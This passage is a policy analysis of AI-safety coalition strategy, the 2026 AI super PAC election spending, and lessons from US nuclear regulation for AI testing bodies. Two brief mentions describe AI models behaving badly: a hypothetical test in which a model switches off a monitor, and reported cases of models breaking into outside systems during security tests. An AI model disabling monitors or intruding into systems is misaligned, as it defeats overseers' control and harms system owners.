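Some of the newer coalitions oppose the super PAC Leading the Future as well as its policy. In April 2026 The Tech Oversight Project's *Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Democrats in Congress, five of them by name, to disavow an endorsement from the super PAC. Thirteen other groups signed it, including child safety, disability rights and AI safety organisations. The letter describes the super PAC as funded by "Donald Trump's biggest backers" and argues that its support for preemption endangers children and workers. That may persuade Democrats, but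 Republican allies of the 2025 coalition could not easily have signed it.

More than 50 organisations, including the Sunrise Movement and Indivisible, support QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a pledge to refuse Leading the Future's money. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, all Democrats, have signed it. The supporters' reasons range from immigration enforcement to the effect of data centres on local air and water. Tom Perriello, a candidate in Virginia, mentioned existential risk. This range helps recruitment, but a group that joins to defend AI safety laws will appear beside campaigns on immigration and the environment.

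A super PAC cannot give money to candidates, so a candidate who signs the pledge has no direct way to stop it from advertising on her behalf. The pledge works by embarrassment, and QuitGPT says it wants to make the super PAC "toxic". Its headline also claims that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, which OpenAI denies funding. The page correctly names the individual donors further down, but an opponent will quote the headline, and every organisation on the list may have to explain it.

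One supporter, Voters of Tomorrow, objects to elections becoming "proxy wars between AI companies". That objection also applies to Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund. A coalition that condemns company money on one side should decide what it thinks of company money on the other before a reporter asks about it.

In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A separate project can use speakers and arguments that conservatives trust, without asking them to endorse attacks on Trump. It should give Republicans the same facts that Democrats get, because an opponent can easily show two contradictory leaflets side by side. It should also name its funder, or it will confirm the suspicion that conservative support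 for AI safety is "astroturf".

### A written agreement

Members should settle their terms before they publish anything together. A coalition against preemption could adopt something like this:

> We ask Congress not to override state AI safety laws unless it replaces them with duties at least as strict. We have no joint position on anything else, including companies and candidates. We will reject any deal that protects some members' laws and abandons others'. No member may negotiate for the rest. Each member speaks for itself and answers for its own statements. Any member may leave at any time, and we will remove its name within one working day.

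The single aim lets groups that disagree about immigration or data centres work together. The limit on separate deals is meant for offers like the one Cruz made to Blackburn. Before signing, each member should write down what it would accept in exchange for preemption, such as mandatory testing of advanced models or a five-year limit. If the answers conflict, as they did in the tobacco movement, finding out early lets the members narrow the aim or agree to separate if a particular offer arrives.

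The coalition also needs a quick way to make decisions. Three people from different kinds of organisation could consult the members within hours and have authority to repeat the agreed position but not to change it. A coalition that needs a week to approve a statement could not have responded to the Blackburn–Cruz deal before it ended.

Coalition members are more convincing when they speak for themselves than when they repeat a script. A parent can describe what happened to her child, a state legislator can defend a law he wrote, and an engineer can explain how a test works. Members should share a sheet of checked facts but write their own statements. If a member publishes a false claim, the others should privately ask for a correction. If the member refuses, they should say publicly that they do not support the claim.

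Some members will leave for good reasons. In Texas, after legislators added preemption to a bill raising the age for buying tobacco to 21, one organisation left the coalition supporting it. *Adoption of Tobacco 21* quotes an advocate who recalled that "they never came back on". A clear rule about leaving can let a member go without a public quarrel, though it would not have kept that group in. The member should tell the others before it tells the press, and neither side should reveal the other's private plans.

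New members should declare their main funders. ASSIST's Minnesota coalition had promised to welcome any organisation, and a lawyer working for the tobacco industry recommended that affected businesses join. In Colorado, someone apparently working for a public relations firm attended a meeting dressed as a student and reported back. Checks on new members won't catch every such visitor, so sensitive plans should stay in a small group. Each organisation should keep its own files, especially if a member is a public body whose records outsiders can request.

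### Whether research groups should join

Advocacy groups usually gain from joining a coalition because they need votes. A research group can contribute expertise, but a legislator who sees its name on a campaign letter may treat the group's next test result as part of the campaign.

Experiments suggest that some kinds of public statement reduce trust more than others. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans posts by a fictional climate scientist. Calling for action on climate change did not measurably reduce the scientist's credibility, but calling for more nuclear power plants did. Siding with a candidate seems riskier. Floyd Zhang found in 2023 that Trump supporters trusted the journal *Nature* much less after reading that it had endorsed Joe Biden. The endorsement did little to change people's views of the candidates. Neither experiment involved an AI laboratory or a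 coalition, but both suggest that a research group should avoid a letter framed around Trump.

A research group can reasonably sign a narrow statement within its expertise, for example that developers should let outsiders test their most powerful models. It should not sign the pledge against Leading the Future, because that pledge concerns elections. US law also bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, so a lawyer would have to check how close such a campaign comes to doing that.

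A research group that stays outside the coalition can still help by publishing its evidence and briefing anyone who asks, including the coalition's opponents, on the same terms. It should correct either side when they misquote its results. Suppose a test showed only that a model switched off a monitor in a simulated office. If an advocacy group claims the test proved that AI will escape human control, the researchers should correct the claim, even while a vote is approaching.

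Research groups have more reason to join an alliance that defends its members and takes no position on policy. Members could share a lawyer, templates for answering records requests, and a log of subpoenas and complaints. ASSIST's states took years to discover that they were receiving similar requests, and a shared log could have revealed the pattern within weeks.

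## Defending a safety regulator or its critics: the nuclear record

A regulator under attack has fewer ways to reply than a campaign coalition does. Legislators set its budget, so it can't treat a hostile committee as an enemy. It must rule on applications from the companies that criticise it, and a court may overturn a ruling if officials seem to have decided beforehand. It speaks mainly through rules, licences and testimony, which follow fixed procedures and can take months.

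In October 1971, James Schlesinger, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an industry audience that the agency's job was "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of nuclear regulation. This was a sharp change for an agency that had spent years promoting nuclear power. Nuclear regulators have since faced attacks both from people who thought their rules too weak and from companies that thought them too strict.

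### Gofman and Tamplin

In 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin estimated that there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the United States received the permitted dose of radiation. The permitted average for the population was about 0.17 rem (a unit of radiation dose) per person a year, or 34 million rem in total for 200 million people. The estimate therefore implies about 5 extra cancers for every 10,000 people who receive 1 rem.

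This estimate was not high by later standards. Davidson (2005), in *Radiation*, reports that US regulators were by then using 8.46, and that a National Research Council review had put the risk a third higher. Gofman and Tamplin later raised their estimate to 32,000 cancers, which works out at 9.4 per 10,000.

The weak point in the two scientists' estimate was the dose it assumed. The AEC answered that the whole country could not receive the radiation allowed at a plant's boundary. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1% in gases. If everyone had received 1% of the permitted dose, the same calculation would give 170 cancers a year, and most people lived too far from a reactor to receive even that. The AEC also objected that the two scientists had inferred the effects of low doses from evidence about high ones. Gofman made calm discussion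 harder by calling the standards "legalized murder".

The AEC thus had a strong topic rebuttal but undermined it by taking away most of Tamplin's staff. After that, outsiders could not tell whether the other scientists the agency funded agreed with it or were afraid to disagree.

In June 1971 the AEC proposed design objectives that would in effect cut permitted releases about 100-fold. Gofman and Tamplin had first asked for a tenfold cut. Industry and many radiation specialists protested, while many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the change, so the concession won it little trust.

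Calabrese writes in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* that Gofman's Senate testimony in early 1970 prompted the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee on radiation risk, which examined the two scientists' claims. If the AEC had asked for an outside review at the start, it would not have had to judge its own critics.

### The emergency cooling hearings

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In 1966 the AEC set up a task force on meltdowns at the urging of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The task force concluded that if emergency cooling failed in one of the newer, larger reactors, radioactive material could escape from the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on a cooling system that engineers had barely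 tested. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on emergency cooling to the development of a new type of reactor.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the cooling water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the simulated break. The model differed from a real reactor in design as well as size, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, and hurriedly issued interim rules in June 1971.

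The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which decades later refused Lamar Smith's demand for its emails, called these rules "operationally vague and meaningless". The AEC agreed to hold a public hearing covering all plants, partly so that the question would not delay individual licences. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), who took part for UCS, the other participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and an alliance of 60 citizens' groups, for which UCS did the technical work. AEC employees sat on the hearing board.

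UCS had less money to spend than the manufacturers, but it could cross-examine witnesses. An official can ignore a journalist's difficult question, but a witness at a hearing has to respond on the record and then face a follow-up. Cross-examination only helps a critic who knows the subject well. According to an NRC transcript, Daniel Ford had also assisted a lawyer with cross-examination at a hearing on a single plant's licence, where the lawyer said Ford had helped write a UCS report on the AEC's rules.

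The hearings took up 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the value of the interim rules, which made front-page news. Scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared some of UCS's doubts, though not its alarmist language.

The final rule made small but important changes. The cooling rules of the 1970s led one plant to close and others to go through slow redesigns, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a policy group that favours nuclear innovation. Critics wanted 20 plants closed or their power reduced, but a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1975, in Environmental Law Reporter).

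The hearings damaged the AEC's credibility more than they damaged the rule itself. According to the NRC's history, this was because of the AEC's haste and its failure to admit how serious the uncertainty was. The hearings were only one reason Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, since the 1973 oil embargo had also increased demands for an agency that could license plants faster.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania gave both sides some support. The emergency cooling system began to work as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The cooling water had escaped through a valve that was stuck open, not through a large broken pipe, so the accident did not settle the question the hearings had examined.

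### The 1998 budget threat

After Three Mile Island, the NRC inspected plants more closely, and their owners increasingly complained that inspectors wasted their time on minor matters. In a 1994 study for the industry, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests. The NRC's inspector general partly confirmed the complaint about priorities. Meanwhile, employees at the Millstone plant in Connecticut accused the agency of ignoring safety violations, and in 1997 Congress's auditors faulted it for tolerating declining performance at some plants.

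In June 1998 a Senate subcommittee proposed cutting more than 700 of the NRC's 2,934 staff, about 24%. Its draft report compared the agency unfavourably with the French and Japanese regulators. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, replied the day before the full committee was due to consider the plan. In her *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), she warned that the plan would cut more than 500 plant oversight posts, nearly 40% of the staff responsible for reactor safety. She added that France had one public utility with three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities with about 80 designs.

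Jackson accepted that the NRC could improve and promised to examine the committee's criticisms. This was a good reply for a regulator because she said which work the cut would damage and corrected a misleading comparison without questioning the senators' motives.

At a Senate hearing in July, Joe Colvin, head of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, called for "immediate, fundamental changes in policy and culture". He also urged Congress to authorise the NRC's budget one year at a time, according to Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*. Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight more on measured performance and estimated risk.

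The NRC suspended its old system for assessing plants and, after trials at eight reactors, introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Under this system, inspectors grade each problem by its importance to safety, and the NRC increases its scrutiny accordingly. The NRC's budget for 2000 had 175 fewer posts than its 1998 budget (NRC 1999). This was about 6% of the staff and a quarter of the cut that Jackson had opposed.

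The industry praised the new process, but the NRC had been moving towards it before the threat. In 1995 it had adopted a policy of using risk estimates more widely. David Lochbaum of UCS, a frequent critic of the agency, also gave the new process qualified support. In *Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*, he said it addressed many of his group's concerns and looked sound on paper, but that the old process had too.

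He judged the budget threat much more harshly. *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget* (2012), from the campaign site San Onofre Safety, quotes him as calling 4 June 1998 the day the NRC "even stopped pretending to be an aggressive regulator".

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking tubes had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held in the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

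The NRC had asked owners of similar plants to inspect these tubes by 31 December 2001, or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but compromised on a mid-February shutdown. The anti-nuclear group NIRS published an account by critics who stressed that cracks had already turned up at every similar US plant.

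The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about its cost to FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. Richard Meserve, by then the NRC's chairman, replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He accepted part of one of the five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

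Some of the evidence suggests that the 1998 accommodation contributed. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a "good performer", so it did fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. Staff also used a risk estimate when deciding to let the plant wait. GAO's consultants found that the estimate understated the danger and that nobody had calculated its uncertainty. GAO also criticised the new oversight process for missing early signs that a plant was becoming less safe.

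But the timing weakens the argument. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC inspection team found evidence of corrosion from at least 1998, two years before the new process began. Resident inspectors had seen acid deposits on the vessel and in clogged air monitors but had not understood what they meant. If the corrosion lasted four years, the delay of about six weeks was only 3% of that time. The last weeks were the most dangerous, though, because the hole was deepest then.

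The new emphasis on risk also did not by itself justify the delay. Even the flawed estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted, so staff who took it seriously had a reason to close the plant. The accommodation may have made the agency more willing to compromise with FirstEnergy in late 2001, but no plant stayed under the old process for comparison. It probably did not cause inspectors to miss the corrosion.

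An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two (NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*). By the time of GAO's report, more than half of the agency's planned actions were still outstanding. Lochbaum also investigated the case himself, using freedom of information law to obtain NRC documents, and argued that the agency had been failing before anyone found the hole (Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002)). Tobacco companies used the same kind of request to exhaust health departments, but Lochbaum's example shows why a regulator should not treat every large request as harassment.

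### The case that regulators are too cautious

Supporters of nuclear power argue that fear of accidents has itself done harm. Longstreth and colleagues point out that, counting both accidents and air pollution, nuclear power is far safer than coal and about as safe as renewable energy. If a safety rule stops a reactor from replacing a coal plant, people may die from the extra pollution. A regulator that counts only nuclear accidents will miss those deaths.

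The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took 13. Some later requirements were a response to real failures at Three Mile Island. High costs also had other causes, including slower growth in electricity demand, rising wages and expensive finance, so the regulator is not solely to blame.

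The supporters also question the NRC's use of the linear no-threshold model to estimate the harm from small doses. The model assumes that extra cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no safe level. If 10,000 people each received 1 rem, the figure of 8.46 would mean eight or nine extra cancers. But roughly 4,000 of them would develop cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily change that number by 50. Researchers therefore struggle to detect the effect of a small dose directly.

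Scientists disagree about the risk from low doses of radiation. According to *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model*, some think the model underestimates the risk, while others think low doses are harmless or even beneficial. The UN's scientific committee on radiation still considers a no-threshold model justified. In 2021 the NRC refused petitions to abandon the model, although it accepted that nobody can generally tell whether very low doses cause any extra disease. In 2025 scientists at Idaho National Laboratory recommended that the NRC reconsider.

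### The 2025 order and the new rules

President Trump adopted much of this case in Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. He accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and told it to revise its rules and guidance within 18 months. He also ordered fixed licensing deadlines and staff cuts outside reactor licensing. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

Some objections came from people who want more reactors. Longstreth and colleagues report that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear energy, feared the dismissal could weaken public support for it. *Trump is Gutting the NRC. Nuclear Deployment Will Face the Consequences* (Burns, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) argues that people will trust nuclear power only if they trust its regulator. Stephen Burns is a former NRC chairman, and his co-authors are from Third Way, a think tank that has long supported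 reforming the agency.

The NRC has carried out the order quickly. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a reactor licensing proposal that runs to 553 pages. The changes to licensing and oversight would cover existing plants as well as new ones (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). By September the agency had almost finished proposing the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

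The most disputed proposal concerns the rule that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limits. The NRC would replace this rule with set actions that become stricter as a worker's potential dose rises, but would keep the no-threshold model. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the dose limits would stay the same and the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*).

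That description leaves out parts of the proposal. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers noted that the proposal would let plants average some workers' doses over several years and, in certain circumstances, request higher limits for the public. They supported more efficient rules but asked Nieh to justify each change and to list formal objections from his staff. A month earlier, Nieh (2026) had refused Senator Patty Murray's request for more than 45 days of public comment on the radiation proposal.

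The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October. Companies can now support a licence application with test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has approved, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their commercial reactor differs from the tested one. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, provided NRC staff have time to check the differences.

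In November the NRC announced that it would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards mainly to new designs and important safety questions. The change should free the committee's members from reviewing familiar reactors, and its chairman supported it (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). But the committee first warned about meltdowns in the 1960s, when companies were building larger versions of a familiar design. The effect of the change will depend on whether the NRC treats a much larger version of a familiar reactor as new.

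### Comparing the responses

| Response | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resist and punish a critic | The AEC rejected Gofman and Tamplin's estimate and cut Tamplin's staff | It proposed much stricter limits anyway and won little trust |
| Hold a hearing | The AEC let UCS question its experts | The rule improved and most plants kept running, but the AEC lost credibility |
| Object to a cut, then accommodate | The NRC defended its staff and changed its oversight | It lost 175 posts instead of more than 700, but missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse |
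| Carry out a president's order | The NRC is rewriting its rules | Changes came quickly, but their effect on safety is unknown |

The hearing was the best way to settle a technical question, because UCS could test the AEC's claims and the AEC could show where its critics exaggerated. Much of the embarrassment came from test results the AEC had hidden. A hearing would have been less useful in 1998, because senators could cut the budget whatever the experts concluded. Jackson's facts and concessions probably helped to limit the cut, although nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

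### Government AI testing bodies

Governments have created bodies to test advanced AI, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both belong to government departments, and neither began with the power to license models or with fixed-term commissioners like the NRC's. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the bodies' names. A minister can change such a body's priorities or leadership more easily than Congress could change the NRC's in 1998. The body may also rely on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which gives its staff a reason to avoid offending those companies.

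A testing body can protect itself by deciding in writing, before it tests a model, which results would lead it to recommend a delay. NRC staff had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, and they took more than a year to explain their decision on Davis-Besse. The testers should also record how uncertain each result is and who made the final decision. If a test produces an alarming result under artificial conditions, they should publish both the result and the conditions, after removing details that would help an attacker. They should also publish their reasons if a minister overrules them.

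The testers should keep checking companies that have a good record. Suppose a flaw persists through four releases of a model and a full test would always find it. If the testers choose half the releases at random for a full test, they have a 6% chance of missing the flaw every time. If they relax their checks because the company has a good record, and test only one release in ten, the chance rises to 66% (0.9⁴).

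When a legislator threatens the testing body's budget, the body can follow Jackson's example by listing the tests it would have to stop and admitting which complaints are fair. If a company is right that a test is slow and adds nothing, the body should shorten or drop it, after checking whether the test would catch a rare but serious failure. Its staff should not organise a campaign against the legislator, because a company could later cite that as evidence of bias.

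Outside experts have more freedom to repeat a test, submit a technical comment or ask the body to let independent specialists question its staff in public, with a closed session for security secrets. These experts should say when the testers are wrong, even during a budget fight, because their support is worth more if it isn't automatic. They also need their own access to models and copies of public data, or they could lose their evidence when a new minister closes a testing programme.

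Advocacy groups can lobby legislators for protections that testers cannot seek themselves, such as multi-year funding, limits on dismissing the director and an independent advisory committee. These are not a complete defence, since the NRC had fixed terms and an advisory committee and still lost a commissioner. The groups should describe the testers as referees, not allies, and should keep asking for the same protections when the testers clear a model that the groups had called dangerous.

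## Responding to election spending

An industry can try to defeat the legislators who propose a safety law instead of arguing with the researchers who supply evidence for it. The super PAC Leading the Future attempted this in the 2026 US elections. Safety organisations could not all respond in the same way, because US law allows some of them to campaign and forbids others from doing so.

### Who may campaign

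| Organisation | What it may do in an election | Main limit | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Publish research, and brief all candidates on equal terms | It may not support or oppose any candidate | It can usually keep them private |
| "Social welfare" nonprofit | Lobby freely, and campaign for or against candidates | Campaigning may not be its main activity | It can usually keep them private |
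| Super PAC | Raise and spend unlimited sums on candidates | It may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them | It must name them, but a donor may be a nonprofit that hides its own |

Nonprofits and shell companies that do not disclose their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, according to the Brennan Center.

Many research groups are charities. If an advertisement misquotes a charity's study, the charity can correct the quotation, as long as it would do the same whichever candidate was involved. It should not tell people to vote against the candidate the advertiser supports. A lawyer should check anything the charity publishes close to an election.

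Staff may donate to candidates as private citizens, but campaign filings list their employers, so opponents can add up the donations from each organisation's staff. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, a page of its campaign finance tracker, shows 56 contributions worth $186,000 from Anthropic staff to the candidate Alex Bores. OpenAI staff made 21 contributions to him, worth $57,500, although OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

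### Leading the Future and its model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked hostile ones. It helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary.

*OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the new network's launch in August 2025. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also Fairshake's spokesman. The network said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China overtake the United States in AI. It wants one national framework for AI, which NOTUS calls a euphemism for blocking state laws. Vlasto says the framework should have "strong and smart guardrails".

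Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million between them. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centres in October 2026. Build American AI, the nonprofit behind the influencer campaign, belongs to the same network.

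### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and has a similar structure. Its parent is the nonprofit Public First Action. Two former members of Congress run its main super PACs. Brad Carson's Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Chris Stewart's Defending Our Values supports Republicans. The network wants stronger AI safeguards. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

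Guardrails Alliance is a smaller super PAC that describes itself as a group of workers and activists. It has helped organise technology workers who want stricter AI rules, and it criticises Leading the Future for relying on industry money. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported.

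Both main networks vary their political message by audience. Koltai found that Leading the Future funded one advertisement calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA. Public First's super PACs also ran advertisements that supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. None of these advertisements mentioned AI, so a safety group had no claim about AI to rebut and could only tell voters who had paid for them and what the payer wanted.

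### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target.

By 19 February the network opposing Public First had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 in reply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In March each side showed journalists a poll suggesting that its own advertisements were working, but the polls contradicted each other, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks eventually spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42% of their total spending on primaries.

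Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher's views were similar to Bores's. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

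In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. He may be partly right, but Public First's advertisements could also explain the rise. Observers expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. The result therefore cannot show whether the attack helped Bores or cost him the seat.

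In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, says that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that the industry will punish anyone who regulates AI without consulting it, and Public First promises to protect them. The warning did not stop Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign and won a state Senate race. But nobody knows how many legislators it deterred, because those who decide not to introduce a bill leave no record.

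### Why the totals differ

News reports give very different sums for the same elections, mostly because they count different groups.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First, for or against Bores |
| $27 million | The same, plus smaller super PACs that supported Bores |
| Over $40 million | All outside spending in the New York primary |
| $37.6 million | Leading the Future's network, in 50 congressional races |
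| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate contests |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together |

The spending totals also depend on the dates of the filings. Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, reports that the network spent $13.2 million supporting Bores. Adding Leading the Future's $8.2 million gives almost exactly Sledge's total. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* puts the same support at $15.03 million as of 1 December, which would raise the two networks' total to about $23 million.

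Adding up every committee's payments can count the same money twice. By early November Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, but $40 million of that went to Think Big and American Mission, which then spent it on advertisements. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* avoids the problem by counting only what the network spent on candidates.

The fundraising figures are harder to reconcile. Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Koltai puts the main donors' gifts at $125 million, but their individual payments on the tracker total $75 million. Unpaid pledges probably explain part of the gap. According to Yildirim's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026), the Brockmans had promised $50 million, twice what they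 gave.

### The autumn retreat

*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff at the end of September that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". In October a representative of Ron Conway, an investor who had given $500,000, said Conway regretted donating. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

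The network also became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

A super PAC can reward allies and claim a high success rate by backing candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, was on the winning side in all 74 of the 2026 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If its money had made no difference and it had won half the competitive races by luck, it could still have advertised a 90% success rate. Legislators who fear a super PAC should ask how it did in close races. Sherrod Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though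 the cryptocurrency industry as a whole spent $64 million trying to stop him.

### The November results

The table shows seven races in which at least one of the two AI networks spent money. The figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
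|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
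| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of its four. In Florida, where they opposed each other, Leading the Future's candidate won. Guardrails Alliance had advertised against Flint and Buckhout, who both lost.

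Party explains these results better than the candidates' positions on AI do. Democrats won control of Congress that night and won all six of these races where they had a candidate. In the seventh, in Nebraska, Ricketts beat an independent. Leading the Future's only winning candidate was a Democrat, and both of Public First's losing candidates were Republicans.

### Weighing the explanations

Safety advocates can cite counter-spending. In New York, super PACs supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, which may have cancelled out the attacks, but he still lost. Guardrails Alliance's autumn campaign was too small to account for losses across the country.

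Public opinion had turned against the industry. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, Andrews attacked her opponent's industry support by calling her "Data Center Darline". But people who dislike AI don't necessarily vote on it. Earlier in 2026, a survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th among 39 issues.

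Hashim and Irwin also blame the year's AI incidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases of its models breaking into outside computer systems during security tests. These disclosures came too late to affect the June primary but may have made Leading the Future's position harder to defend in the autumn.

The effect of OpenAI's staff on Brockman's decision is the best documented. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages. Hashim and Irwin say their own outlet's reporting helped provoke the staff, so exposure may have worked here because it reached people with influence over a donor. Still, Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, so a shortage of money cannot explain why it avoided competitive races.

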